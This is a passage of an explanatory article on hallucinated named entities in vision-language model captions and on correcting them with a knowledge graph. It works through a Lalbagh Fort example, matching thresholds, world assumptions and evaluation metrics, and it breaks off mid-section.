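# Correcting invented entities in image captions with a knowledge graph

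## What image captions get wrong and what a knowledge graph contains

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and usually a text prompt and produce text, write fluent captions of almost any length, but the captions can be wrong. A caption may mention a bench where there is none, give a blue bicycle the wrong colour, or attach the name of one tower to a photo of another. These errors are called hallucinations, which are claims that the image does not support or that are false of what it shows. In one proposed repair, a program looks up the finished caption's names and claims in a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts about the world, and a language model or a template then rewrites whatever failed the check. How much this can achieve depends on how far the errors in captions overlap with the facts in a knowledge graph, and the overlap is smaller than it first appears.

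### How a wrong word gets in

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual design of a VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a trained interface converts these into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model, already trained on an enormous quantity of text, does the writing. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token accordingly. Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, write the step as

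$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $v$ is the image, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens the model has already written, and $\theta$ is the model's trained parameters. The image is only one of the terms to the right of the bar, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it affects the output more than the rest.

The preceding words in a caption can suggest the next one even without the picture, as in "a plate of food with broccoli and a". In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show a captioning model that continued this phrase with "fork" although the picture had no fork. A simpler model that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while another that used only the preceding words predicted fork, then spoon, then bowl. When they removed parts of a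 captioning system piece by piece, the versions that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes like those of the text-only model.

This reliance on textual context over the image is often called a language prior. Ha and colleagues find that it gets stronger as a caption gets longer, with words for absent objects scoring higher and words for present ones scoring lower. They attribute this to the way these models encode position, which makes attention to the image weaken as the text moves further from it. Their experiments use two small models from 2023, so they don't show how large the effect is in current models.

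A model can also form an expectation from the picture itself, once it recognises something familiar. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the count of some part. The altered image might show a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen VLMs answered multiple-choice questions about the counts, averaging 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In 77% of the errors the model gave the usual count, which suggests recall, since miscounting would produce more varied answers. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, while blurring everything except the parts in question raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the animal in the image therefore seems to be at least part of what triggers the usual answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*,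 Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that the models of that year failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo.

Counting is a narrower task than captioning, so these percentages do not apply to captions. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) reports that in some hallucinations the model does use the image but relies on the wrong part of it.

### Kinds of error

In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) sort caption errors into six types. Confusing a dog on the couch with a cat is an object error, blue bicycles with red ones an attribute error, three people with four a number error, and a cup on the left with a cup on the right a relation error. Confusing Steve Jobs with Steve Wozniak is an error about a named entity, which means a particular person, place, building or organisation with a proper name; Wada and colleagues label this type "fact". The sixth type is misread writing,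 such as the words on a sign. Object errors can also include objects that are not in the photo, such as the benches, fence and clouds in a description shown by Bai and colleagues.

A wrong count is a separate error type in the scheme above, but Bai and colleagues treat it as an attribute error, and Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, treat it as an object error. Rates of "attribute errors" from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each paper classifies wrong counts.

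One error can also lead to others. If a model writes "apples" in its first sentence when there are none, it may then place the apples next to something, which adds a relation error. Rohrbach and colleagues measured this effect by running a captioning model twice, once unchanged and once with words for absent objects banned. After a hallucinated word, the words that followed differed between the two runs 47.3% of the time. In one instance, a hallucinated cat led to a hallucinated chair, so a full correction would have to fix both.

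### True of the picture and true of the world

A caption can state a true fact and still describe the picture wrongly. For example, "The Eiffel Tower in Paris" is wrong under a photo of Tokyo Tower, which looks similar, even though the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. We can check the Eiffel Tower's location in an atlas or encyclopaedia, but we need the photo itself to check whether it shows the Eiffel Tower.

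The literature uses the terms faithfulness and factuality for a similar distinction. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe video, divides hallucinations by the evidence needed to check them. Faithfulness is agreement with the visual content, and factuality is agreement with world knowledge. Chen and colleagues define the terms in much the same way for still images, but they classify a misnamed landmark as a factuality error. In their example, a model mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Their classification is understandable, since telling the two apart requires having learned what they look like, but the mistake contradicts no fact about either one. It connects the wrong name to a photo, and a list of facts about the pyramids will not reveal that, however long it is.

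"Tokyo Tower in Osaka" is a different sort of mistake. The name fits the picture but the city is wrong, and anyone with a reference work can catch the error without seeing the photo.

General knowledge can even mislead a corrector, as the four-eared rabbit shows. "A rabbit with four ears" is the right caption for that image, although rabbits normally have two, so a corrector that put general knowledge first would make the caption false.

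### Triples, paths and entries

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka). In *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild*, Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2025) formally define a knowledge graph as $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of entities, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of relation types, and $\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{E} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{E}$ is a set of triples. The entities are the points of the graph, and each triple is a labelled arrow from one point to another.

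A chain of arrows is called a path. *Beyond Generation* (Hossain, 2025), a prototype for correcting landmark captions, uses the triple about Lalbagh Fort together with (Dhaka, capital of, Bangladesh). The path from the fort to Dhaka to Bangladesh has two steps, or hops, and leads to the conclusion that the fort is in Bangladesh, which neither triple contains. That conclusion also needs the rule that a capital lies inside its country, which the program or the language model has to supply. A missing triple is harder to interpret than a present one, because a graph mostly records what is true. If a graph has no arrow from a building to a city, the building may be elsewhere, or nobody may have entered the fact yet.

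The standard example of a large knowledge graph is Wikidata. Volunteers and automated programs edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, hosts it. Each entry, or item, has a number starting with Q, and each relation, or property, has one starting with P, so "Douglas Adams is a human" becomes Q42 P31 Q5. Wikidata has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia service for high-volume users, and some 12,000 properties, according to Zhou and colleagues. BigDATAwire's *Scaling the Knowledge Graph Behind Wikipedia* (2025) reports about 16 billion triples, at a time when there were about 116 million items.

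These totals overstate how many things one can photograph are in Wikidata. According to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, about a third of the items have always been records of scholarly articles. That leaves perhaps 80 million others, but a particular mosque or bridge may still have no entry, or its entry may lack the fact a caption got wrong.

Entity linking means deciding which entry in a knowledge graph a name or an image region refers to, and it has to happen before anything about the entity can be looked up. Names alone can be ambiguous. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "Mercury" is both a planet and a metal, and searching by spelling doesn't distinguish them. Their system takes a photo and a short question about it, and has to return the matching Wikidata number. For a picture of the London Eye, the answer is Q160659, an item that Wikidata connects to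 "wheel" by the relation "instance of". In some earlier systems, a model first wrote a name for the thing in the photo, and a text search then looked for an entry with a similar name. Zhou and colleagues object that this approach discards much of the information in the image.

Looking up an entity by the name in a caption can reinforce a captioning error. If a model has written "Eiffel Tower" under a photo of Tokyo Tower, a text search will find the entry for the Eiffel Tower. That entry matches the name in the caption but describes the wrong building, so every fact in it will be consistent with the mistake.

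Scene graphs are easy to confuse with knowledge graphs because both consist of triples. A scene graph describes the objects and relations in a single image, with triples such as (woman, holding, phone) and (woman, sitting on, bench). These triples apply only to that image, and they don't identify the woman or the city the bench is in. A knowledge graph such as Wikidata could have entries on the city and on benches as a kind of furniture, but not on whether this woman is sitting on one. A scene graph is therefore the natural source for checking what an image shows, provided the program that generated it from the image made no mistakes.

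### Landmark photos, everyday scenes and CHAIR

The pictures in this field are mostly landmark photos and everyday scenes, and Hossain mixes both in one small collection. In a landmark photo, most of the facts depend on the proper name, including the building's city, country, age and purpose. A wrong name leads to the wrong entry in a knowledge graph, which makes the facts that follow wrong too. Everyday scenes typically come from COCO, a public collection of ordinary photos in which people have marked and labelled the objects. Their captions mostly mention common things like dogs, tables and phones, and rarely include a proper name, so an encyclopaedic store of facts is little help in checking whether there is a dog in the room.

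For everyday scenes the usual measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that people have annotated in the image, and it comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

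Lower scores are better for both CHAIR<sub>i</sub> and CHAIR<sub>s</sub>. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo with no bench, mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/3, or 0.33. If it is the only caption in the set, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1.

A correction method can improve one form of CHAIR and leave the other unchanged. Suppose four captions mention 3, 4, 5 and 8 objects, 20 in all. The longest mentions two objects that are absent from its image, one of the others mentions one, and the remaining two captions have no errors. CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, is 3/20, or 15%. CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, the share of captions with at least one absent object, is 2/4, or 50%. If a corrector deletes one of the two absent objects from the longest caption, CHAIR<sub>i</sub>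 falls to 2/19, about 10.5%, but CHAIR<sub>s</sub> stays at 50% because that caption still contains an error.

The bench caption comes from the 2018 paper in which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR. They had noticed that the usual scores, which measure similarity to captions written by people, did not reliably drop when a caption included invented objects. On one of those scores, CIDEr, the bench caption got 0.87, while a caption that mentioned only the woman and her phone got 0.54. Captions at the time were single sentences of about nine words, and the "s" in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> stands for "sentence". Recent work counts whole captions instead. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, prompts for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. A long caption has many more chances to contain at least one error, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> values for short and long captions are not comparable.

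CHAIR is also narrow. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to 80 kinds of object from COCO. They used a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and took a precaution so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if people outlined it in the image or mentioned it in their own captions. The measure does not cover colours, numbers, relations or proper names. Tower is not among the 80 kinds, so the caption "The Eiffel Tower in Paris" under a photo of Tokyo Tower does not raise either score.

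## How a caption is checked against a knowledge graph and rewritten

Hossain's landmark prototype uses post-hoc correction. It checks and rewrites a caption after the VLM has written it, without changing the model. Each step receives only the previous step's output, so later steps cannot recover a claim that an earlier step dropped.

### From the photo to a list of names

Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small open VLM from Alibaba with about two billion parameters, writes the base caption. spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, then extracts the caption's named entities. It uses a trained model to mark phrases and give each one a type, such as FAC for buildings and other facilities, GPE for countries and cities, or ORG for organisations.

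Hossain's sample output labels "the Lalbagh fort" as a facility, "Dhaka" and "Bangladesh" as geopolitical entities (GPE), and "UNESCO World Heritage Site" as an organisation. The last label is wrong, because World Heritage Site is a status that UNESCO gives to places. Correcting it wouldn't help much, because checking whether the fort has that status requires a relation between the two in the graph, and none of the relation types that Hossain lists covers it.

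Ordinary nouns such as "dog", "lawn" or "tourist" do not normally count as named entities, so they don't get onto the list.

### A graph built by hand

Hossain chose the graph's contents to suit landmark photos. The graph covers historical buildings, monuments and religious structures that often appear in image descriptions, along with the cities, administrative divisions and countries around them and some physical and historical features. It includes Lalbagh Fort because public datasets seldom cover such heritage sites, which makes the fort a useful test of how a VLM handles an unfamiliar building.

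The knowledge graph uses few relations. Hossain mentions three categories of relation but describes only two. Spatial relations include "located in" and "capital of", and structural relations include "religious structure" and "landmark type". Each relation has a direction, but the program can follow it either way, from a fort to its city or from a city to its forts.

Hossain does not give the number of entities but reports an average of 2.5 connections per entity. Each connection joins two entities, so there are five relations for every four entities. Any two related entities are at most three steps apart. Among the facts about Lalbagh Fort, the longest route runs from "mosque" to the fort, then to Dhaka, then to Bangladesh, which is three steps if the program ignores the direction of the arrows.

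Searching only short routes takes less computation, but short routes can still mislead. Suppose the graph also had Delhi's Red Fort, another historical building. A program could then go from Lalbagh Fort to "historical building", then to the Red Fort, then to Delhi. This three-step route gives no information about where Lalbagh Fort is. The program therefore has to consider which relations a route uses and in which direction, not just whether a route exists.

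### The same facts in three formats

Hossain writes the graph's facts in three ways. Here are the four facts about Lalbagh Fort as triples:

- (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka)
- (Dhaka, capital of, Bangladesh)
- (Lalbagh Fort, landmark type, historical building)
- (Lalbagh Fort, religious structure, mosque)

As a hierarchy, they become an indented tree:

- Lalbagh Fort
  - located in: Dhaka
    - capital of: Bangladesh
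  - landmark type: historical building
  - religious structure: mosque

And as bullet points, each fact is a short statement about one entity:

- Lalbagh Fort: located in Dhaka
- Dhaka: capital of Bangladesh
- Lalbagh Fort: landmark type historical building
- Lalbagh Fort: religious structure mosque

Triples make it easy to check one stated relation, and a program can chain them into paths. The hierarchy clearly shows what lies inside what, which helps with wrong cities and countries, although Hossain notes that some chains of inference take more computation in this form. Bullet points suit quick lookups of a single attribute and fit easily into a prompt, but they work poorly for longer reasoning. For example, Hossain's bulleted sample omits the link between Dhaka and Bangladesh, so a reader can't infer the fort's country from it.

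A program could convert any of these formats into the others without loss, provided they hold the same facts. The choice of format matters mainly when a language model has to read the facts, and then small changes of wording matter too. In Hossain's tree, "religious structure: mosque" becomes "structure: mosque", which a model could easily take to mean that the fort is a mosque, when in fact its grounds contain a mosque, a tomb and an audience hall.

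When the system uses all three formats together, it looks for explicit relations in the triples, then for containment in the hierarchy, and then for attributes in the bullet points.

### Matching names that are spelled differently

To look up a name, the program first tries an exact match, but "the Lalbagh fort" could fail to match just because the entry reads "Lalbagh Fort". If there is no exact match, the program uses fuzzy matching, which accepts an entry that is close enough.

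Hossain measures closeness with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular embedding model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. This model's embeddings have 384 numbers, according to *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a paper on reusing answers to similar questions. Each list defines an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions, and texts with related meanings tend to get arrows that point in similar directions.

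Hossain doesn't name the formula that turns two embeddings into a score, but the usual choice for this model is cosine similarity. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{384} u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k} u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k} v_k^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The program compares the name from the caption with every entry in the graph and accepts the highest-scoring entry if its score is at least 0.85, which means the two arrows are at most about 32 degrees apart.

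Names that match, exactly or fuzzily, go into a set that Hossain calls verified entities. The rest go into a set of potential hallucinations.

The 0.85 cut-off looks more like a convention than a finding. Hossain does not compare it with other values. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) uses the same embedding model and cut-off to merge duplicate entries, and leaves systematic testing of other values to future work.

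### Why similar names are not enough

Embedding models of this kind learn to put related texts close together, even though those texts often describe different things. For example, Lalbagh is also the name of a botanical garden in Bengaluru, about 1,800 kilometres from the fort.

Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, tested the model that Hossain uses on invented records of companies and people. Each test had an original record, a reworded version of it, and a similar record of a different entity. One company had an address in Nîmes. The same address with its parts reordered scored 0.9867 against the original, while a record that moved the company to Paris scored 0.9891. Any cut-off that accepted the reordered address would therefore also accept the Paris record.

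Narayana and colleagues give five company examples for this model, and in all five the record of the different company scores above 0.85. In their five examples about people, true matches score too low. Four of the five fall below 0.85, and shortening "Nuru Tadesse" to "Nuru T." and dropping the country lowered one to 0.7502. They selected these examples as illustrations, and the examples are whole sentences with addresses, so the scores for bare landmark names will differ. The model also had trouble separating true from false matches in the full test of 2,000 cases, where the true match scored at least 0.10 higher than the false one in only 64% of cases. Further training on similar examples raised this to 93%, so part of the problem is that a general-purpose model was used for a task it was not trained to do.

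People's names cause similar trouble. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that the embeddings of similar names for different people, such as John Adams and John Hamm, are hard to tell apart from those of true matches. In a trial with 50 such names, embedding each name with a relation and comparing the embeddings by cosine gave the clearest separation.

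A place can also have two names that look nothing alike. Lalbagh Fort, for example, is also known as Fort Aurangabad. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tried several methods of linking US government suppliers to their parent companies by name, including sentence embeddings. Where the two names had no distinctive word in common, the best method found under 5% of the links. This task is harder than recognising one building under two names, because a parent and its subsidiary are separate companies. But in both cases, the link can't be worked out from the spelling. For landmarks, a practical remedy is to store the known alternative names with each entry.

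### Where to set the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the program accepts the wrong entry, such as the garden instead of the fort, and checks the caption against facts about something else. If it is too high, the program rejects a correct name with an unusual spelling and treats a true statement as suspect. Raising the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

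*DELICATE* (2025), a system that links names in historical Italian texts to Wikipedia and Wikidata, shows that a high threshold can cause many names to be labeled missing when they do have entries. A trained classifier estimates the probability that each candidate entry is the right one. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the system labels the name as missing, meaning that it has no entry. On passages from the notebooks of the poet Giacomo Leopardi, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of missing names that the system caught from 26% to 90%. But the share of its "missing" labels that were correct was only 21% at the low setting and fell to 15% at the high one. On writings by the politician Aldo Moro, where very few names were missing, that share fell from 12.5% to 4%.

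The best compromise was a threshold of 0.4 for Leopardi and 0.2 for Moro. These are classifier probabilities, so we can't use them to set the cosine threshold. But the difference between them suggests that a single value chosen in advance is unlikely to work well for every collection of photos and every graph.

*Survey on Semantic Interpretation of Tabular Data* (2024) lists four common ways to decide that a name has no entry: the search returns no candidates, the best score is below a threshold, a separate model decides, or the linking model chooses "none of these". *DELICATE* also tried giving a language model the ten best candidates, with their types and dates, and letting it pick one or none. On a collection of music periodicals in which 29% of the names had no entry, this raised accuracy from 59% to 70%.

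### Checking relations and rewriting

After matching the names, Hossain's program checks the relations between the verified ones and reports the confirmed facts, the discrepancies and a confidence score for each check. Hossain does not explain how the program works out which relation a sentence expresses. spaCy lists "Lalbagh Fort" and "Dhaka" whether the caption places the fort in Dhaka or only compares it with a building there, so the program can't identify the relation from that list alone.

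The paper also describes the rewriting in three different ways. In the main text, a prompted language model combines the verified facts with the original caption. In a diagram, the system adds the corrected entities to the VLM's prompt, and the VLM writes a new caption. In the appendix, the system uses templates chosen according to the type of error.

A template can replace one city with another and leave every other word alone, but it can handle only the errors that its designer foresaw. A language model can handle more kinds of sentence, but it may change things that were already correct. Sending the entities back to the VLM lets it use the photo again, which could help, but the new caption can contain new hallucinations, so it would need its own check.

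### A worked example: Lalbagh Fort in Delhi

The following example and its variants are made up. Suppose the graph contains the four facts about Lalbagh Fort given earlier and also records that the Red Fort is a historical building in Delhi and that Delhi is in India. A VLM receives a photo of Lalbagh Fort and captions it "Lalbagh Fort in Delhi, India".

1. spaCy extracts three names: Lalbagh Fort, Delhi and India.
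2. Each one exactly matches an entry in the graph, so all three count as verified and there are no suspects. The caption is still wrong, because its error is in how the names fit together.
3. The program checks the relations. Delhi is in India, as the caption has it, but the graph's "located in" arrow from Lalbagh Fort leads to Dhaka. With a rule that a building stands in only one city, this is a contradiction.
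4. The corrector replaces Delhi with Dhaka. If it stopped there, the caption would read "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, India", which is also false. It has to follow the next arrow, from Dhaka to Bangladesh, and replace the country as well.

The result is "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, Bangladesh", which is right. Step 4 is where a path of more than one step is useful.

However, the graph did not show that the city was the part to change. "The Red Fort in Delhi, India" would agree with the graph just as well and needs only one replacement, while the correct repair needs two. A corrector that chose the smallest change would have picked the wrong caption. The correction works because the program assumes that the VLM got the building right and its location wrong. Recognition tests are needed to measure how often VLMs get the building wrong and how often they get the location wrong.

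### Three captions that defeat the check

Suppose the VLM gets the same photo of Lalbagh Fort and writes "The Red Fort in Delhi, India". All three names match entities in the knowledge graph, which also places the Red Fort in Delhi and Delhi in India. The program therefore confirms the caption and leaves it unchanged, although the photo shows a different fort in a different country.

In another case, the photo shows Ahsan Manzil, a former palace in Dhaka, and the caption reads "Ahsan Manzil in Dhaka, Bangladesh". The caption is correct, but the graph has no entry for the palace. The name therefore has no exact or fuzzy match and counts as a potential hallucination. Deleting it would remove the most informative part of the caption, and replacing it with the nearest landmark in the graph would make a true caption false.

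The last caption, "A dog asleep on the lawn at Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka", describes a photo with no dog. "Dog" is not a named entity, so spaCy doesn't extract it and the program never checks it. The fort and the city both pass, so the program leaves the dog in the caption. Extracting more words would not solve this, because the graph has nothing to check the dog against.

A match labelled "verified" therefore doesn't show that the building is in the photo. An exact match shows only that the graph has an entry with the same name, and a fuzzy match shows only that it has an entry whose name gets a similar embedding. A confirmed relation shows only that the graph connects the two entries in the way the caption does. The graph's facts apply to the photo only if the VLM recognised the building correctly and the program linked its name to the right entry.

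### When the graph has no answer

The Ahsan Manzil case depends on how the program treats a gap in the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that is not in the graph and does not follow from it is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a complete list, such as an airline's flights for the day, where an unlisted flight isn't running. Knowledge graphs are mostly incomplete, so *Start from Zero* (2024), a paper on filling in their missing triples, treats the open-world assumption as the appropriate one.

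Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, add a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, under which a gap means "false" only for relations that someone has declared complete. If $q$ is a claim with relation $r$, and $C$ is the set of complete relations, the rules are:

$$\text{verdict}(q) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if the graph contains or implies } q \\ \text{false} & \text{if the graph explicitly rules } q \text{ out} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise, in an open world} \\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise, in a closed world} \\ \text{false if } r \in C \text{, else unknown} & \text{otherwise, with local closure} \end{cases}$$

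The choice of assumption affects only claims that the graph neither supports nor rules out. "Lalbagh Fort in Delhi" fails under all three assumptions if the program has the rule that a building can be in only one city. Without that rule, the open-world verdict would be "unknown", because placing the fort in Dhaka does not by itself exclude Delhi.

A corrector also has to use each verdict to decide whether to accept or reject a claim. *When Verification Fails* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, gives a simple policy for each assumption. A closed-world checker accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and an open-world checker rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. The table applies these policies to the constructed captions, supposing that the program checks every claim and not just the names.

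| Caption | Photo | Is the caption right? | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lalbagh Fort in Delhi | Lalbagh Fort | No | Reject | Reject |
| The Red Fort in Delhi | Lalbagh Fort | No | Accept | Accept |
| Ahsan Manzil in Dhaka | Ahsan Manzil | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| A dog at Lalbagh Fort | Lalbagh Fort, no dog | No | Reject | Accept |
| A dog at Lalbagh Fort | Lalbagh Fort with a dog | Yes | Reject | Accept |

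Under the open-world reading, the palace stays in the caption. Neither reading helps determine whether the dog is in the image, because each gives the same result either way.

Hossain leans towards the closed-world reading and counts an entity's absence from the graph as one sign that it is a hallucination. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that systems which score a claim by looking for a supporting path routinely treat a missing path as evidence against the claim. They list distinguishing "refuted" from "unsupported" claims as one of the field's open problems.

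Local closure would suit a hand-built graph rather well. Its maker could check each landmark in the graph and then declare "located in" complete for those landmarks, while leaving the list of landmarks open. The program could then safely reject a wrong city for a listed landmark and still report that it has no information about Ahsan Manzil, which is not in the graph. Wikidata is too large for anyone to make many such declarations.

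Leaving this rule to a language model would be risky. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models small sets of facts and told them which assumption to use. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depended on the assumption. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of these scenarios, while the other five models did so in between 18% and 78%. Under local closure, three of those five often answered "unknown" even though the relevant list was complete. When the task was to approve, deny or ask for more information, the same three asked in more than a fifth of the cases where they should have denied. Once the claims are written as triples, a few lines of ordinary code could apply the rule without error.

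### What to do with a doubtful name

A corrector that cannot confirm a name can abstain from replacing it, and either delete the claim or leave it in place with a warning. Deletion adds nothing false, but it would remove "Ahsan Manzil" from a correct caption. A warning keeps the information but helps only if someone reads it.

The corrector can also replace a wrong name with a more general term. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) has a language model write a series of increasingly general versions of a statement, each implied by the one before it. "Ahsan Manzil in Dhaka" could become "a former palace in Dhaka" and then "a historical building in Dhaka". For the photo of Lalbagh Fort with the Red Fort caption, the series might run "the Red Fort in Delhi", "a fort in Delhi", "a fort in India", "a fort in South Asia". Only the last is true of the photo. Removing the wrong name isn't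 enough when the caption keeps a location that came with it, and the corrector can't determine from the graph how general the replacement needs to be.

General captions are also easy to get right. "A building" would be true of many landmark photos but of little use. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much detail a system keeps and how much of its output is supported. A caption corrector that generalises should report both measures too.

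The remaining option is to check the image as well, and only this could catch the invented dog or the wrong fort. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relations, and has two models check each element against the image. It acts on a verdict about an object only when both models agree. For a landmark, the system would need to compare the photo with others of the named building, or link the photo to an entry without using the caption, as Zhou and colleagues do. Either way, the correction depends on another model's recognition, which can also be wrong.

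### GraphEval and GraphCorrect

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the graph from the text being checked. It works on summaries of news articles rather than captions. A language model, Claude 2 in the experiments, turns a summary into triples. A second model then compares each triple with the original article and estimates the probability that the article fails to support it. This tests entailment, which is whether one text follows from another. If the probability is above 0.5 for any triple, the summary counts as inconsistent, and the system can identify the triple responsible.

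The "knowledge graph" in this method is the summary in another form, and the article is the source of facts. This avoids some of the difficulties with Hossain's design. The method doesn't need to link names to entries or choose a similarity threshold for them, and its triples can describe common things, such as a dog, as easily as named entities, such as Dhaka. The closed-world reading is also justified here, since a summary is supposed to contain only what is in the article.

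Sansford and colleagues compared three entailment models with and without the step that extracts triples. Extraction raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) by 6.2 points overall. For summaries that averaged 18 words, it made almost no difference, and one model did slightly worse with it. Many captions are about that short, so a similar method would probably help most with long, detailed descriptions.

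Sansford and colleagues' repair method, GraphCorrect, handles one suspect triple at a time. A language model first corrects the triple using the article, then replaces the old information in the summary with the new, without seeing the article. Separating the two steps is meant to stop the model from adding unrelated material. The repaired summaries shared more words with the originals than summaries corrected with a single prompt did. As measured by the detector, GraphCorrect removed between 54% and 70% of the flagged inconsistencies and beat the single prompt in seven of nine comparisons. The same detector found the errors and checked the repairs, so a faulty repair that it failed to flag would count as a success. The researchers therefore call these "believed" corrections and recommend that people assess the results.

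Applying this method to captions would require a text to use in place of the article. An encyclopaedia entry could supply the facts about a landmark, but if a program chose the entry by the name in the caption, the Red Fort caption would pass the check again. A written description of the photo could expose the invented dog, as long as whatever wrote the description had not invented the same dog.

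## The landmark prototype and its results

Hossain tested the landmark prototype on 100 images and reports that it cut the number of hallucinated entities in their captions by roughly 31%, from 55 to 38. That is a difference of 17 names, and how much it shows about the prototype depends on which photos the names came from and what counted as wrong.

### One hundred images from three collections

The images come from Google Landmarks v2, Conceptual Captions and COCO. Hossain took landmark photos from the first as ground truth, added landmark-related pictures from the second for variety, and used everyday scenes from COCO to see how the system copes without a landmark. The design then divides the images by their relation to the knowledge graph:

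- 60% show landmarks that are in the graph.
- 20% show landmarks that are not in the graph, although it has related entries at a higher level, which presumably means their cities or countries.
- 20% are distractors, meaning scenes that are ambiguous or have no landmark.

If the 100 images follow these proportions, the groups have 60, 20 and 20 images. The first group tests whether the program can repair a wrong fact when the graph contains the correct one. The second tests what the program does with a building like Ahsan Manzil, which has no entry in the graph. The third group, the distractors, tests whether it rejects names that the VLM would not be expected to write. This is a sensible design for a small study.

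*Google Landmarks Dataset v2* (Weyand, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) collects over 5 million images of more than 200,000 landmarks. Most of the images come from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia. The landmarks are spread over 246 countries and territories, and churches are by far the most common category. Coverage is uneven because the number of images from a country depends heavily on how active its Commons volunteers are. Most landmarks are also obscure, with 57% having ten images or fewer.

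Each image's label is its Commons category, which names the landmark but doesn't list what a caption could truthfully say about it. Weyand and colleagues also kept pictures that relate to a landmark without showing it, such as floor plans, portraits of the architect and views from the building. A VLM can't reasonably be expected to name a fort from a photo taken on its roof. Hossain selected "landmark-centric" images, which should have excluded most such cases.

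Conceptual Captions has a different limitation as a source of correct names. It pairs web images with cleaned-up versions of the text that web pages supply for them, and it replaces proper names with general terms, such as "actor" for a particular actor. Its captions therefore can't confirm which building a photo shows.

The share of distractors is low compared with what a public service would face. In the test set of Google Landmarks v2, only 1.1% of the 118,000 images show a landmark, because Weyand and colleagues wanted to imitate a visual search app, where most photos are of things like animals, plants and products. A program that attaches a landmark's name to 5% of ordinary photos would make one mistake on 20 distractors, but about 5,800 on the larger test set, which has only some 1,300 photos of landmarks.

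### Entity accuracy and fact verification rate

Hossain devised two scores for the checking stage. The first is entity accuracy:

$$\text{EA} = \frac{\text{names correctly matched to the graph} + \text{false names correctly detected}}{\text{all names in the caption}} \times 100\%$$

In a made-up example, the caption "The Ruby Gate at Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, Bangladesh" contains four names. The fort, city and country are correct and have entries in the graph, but the Ruby Gate does not exist. If the program does not flag the false name, entity accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. If it finds no match for "Ruby Gate" above the threshold and flags it, entity accuracy is (3 + 1)/4, or 100%.

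At this point the caption still mentions the Ruby Gate. If the corrector then deletes the name, the score is 3/3, still 100%, so the only step that helps a reader does not change the score. A caption made up entirely of false names would also score 100% if the program flagged them all. Entity accuracy measures how well the program sorts names into true and false, so a score of 78% does not mean that 78% of the names in the corrected captions are right.

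The second score is the fact verification rate:

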